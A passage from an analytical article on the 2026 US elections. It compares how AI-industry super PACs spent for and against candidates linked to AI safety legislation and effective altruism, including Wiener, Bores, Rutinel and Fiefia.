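Scott Wiener, who wrote both of California's frontier AI bills, ran for Congress in San Francisco the same year. Think Big's spending records to 1 December contain nothing for or against him, although he looked like an even better target than Bores. His SB 1047 was stricter than the RAISE Act that Hochul signed, and critics had been calling that bill's supporters effective altruists since 2024. Leading the Future may have thought that a relatively obscure Assembly member would be easier to beat than a well-known state senator. Three days after Bores lost, Kovacevich called the New York primary the only election so far in which both sides of the AI industry had fought over the same race. Wiener didn't face the kind of campaign that Bores did, so his race provides no evidence of whether Bores's replies would have worked for someone else.

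Manny Rutinel's race in Colorado is the most interesting comparison from the November midterms. Rutinel has closer ties to effective altruism than Bores, and after winning his primary he faced the Republican congressman Gabe Evans. Jobs and Democracy PAC spent $599,445 against Evans, while Think Big spent nothing on Rutinel. Spending records don't show whether Evans or his allies used the label or how Rutinel answered it. They do show that Public First Action's network was willing to support a candidate with EA ties openly in the autumn, after hiding its part in his primary until after the vote.

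The two networks' overall records don't show how the replies fared either, because both networks mostly support incumbents, who usually win regardless of what anyone says about their donors. According to an article on the 2026 primaries that Rep. Lieu's office reposted, 25 of the 28 candidates Leading the Future had backed had won and two had yet to face voters. Public First Action had lost only one of its 11 races, the one in which it backed Bores.

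Doug Fiefia's race in Utah is a more useful comparison because The Dossier had used the label against his work, describing his AI bill as the project of people connected to effective altruism. The White House had helped to kill the bill. Fiefia, a Republican, spent his campaign for the state Senate criticising AI super PACs and "tech oligarch" money, and he won his primary on the same day that Bores lost. So a Republican candidate can counter-attack donors and still win a primary if he leaves Trump out of it. Fiefia also had the advantage of running without the kind of outside support that Bores had by June, when others had funded $19 million of advertising for him.
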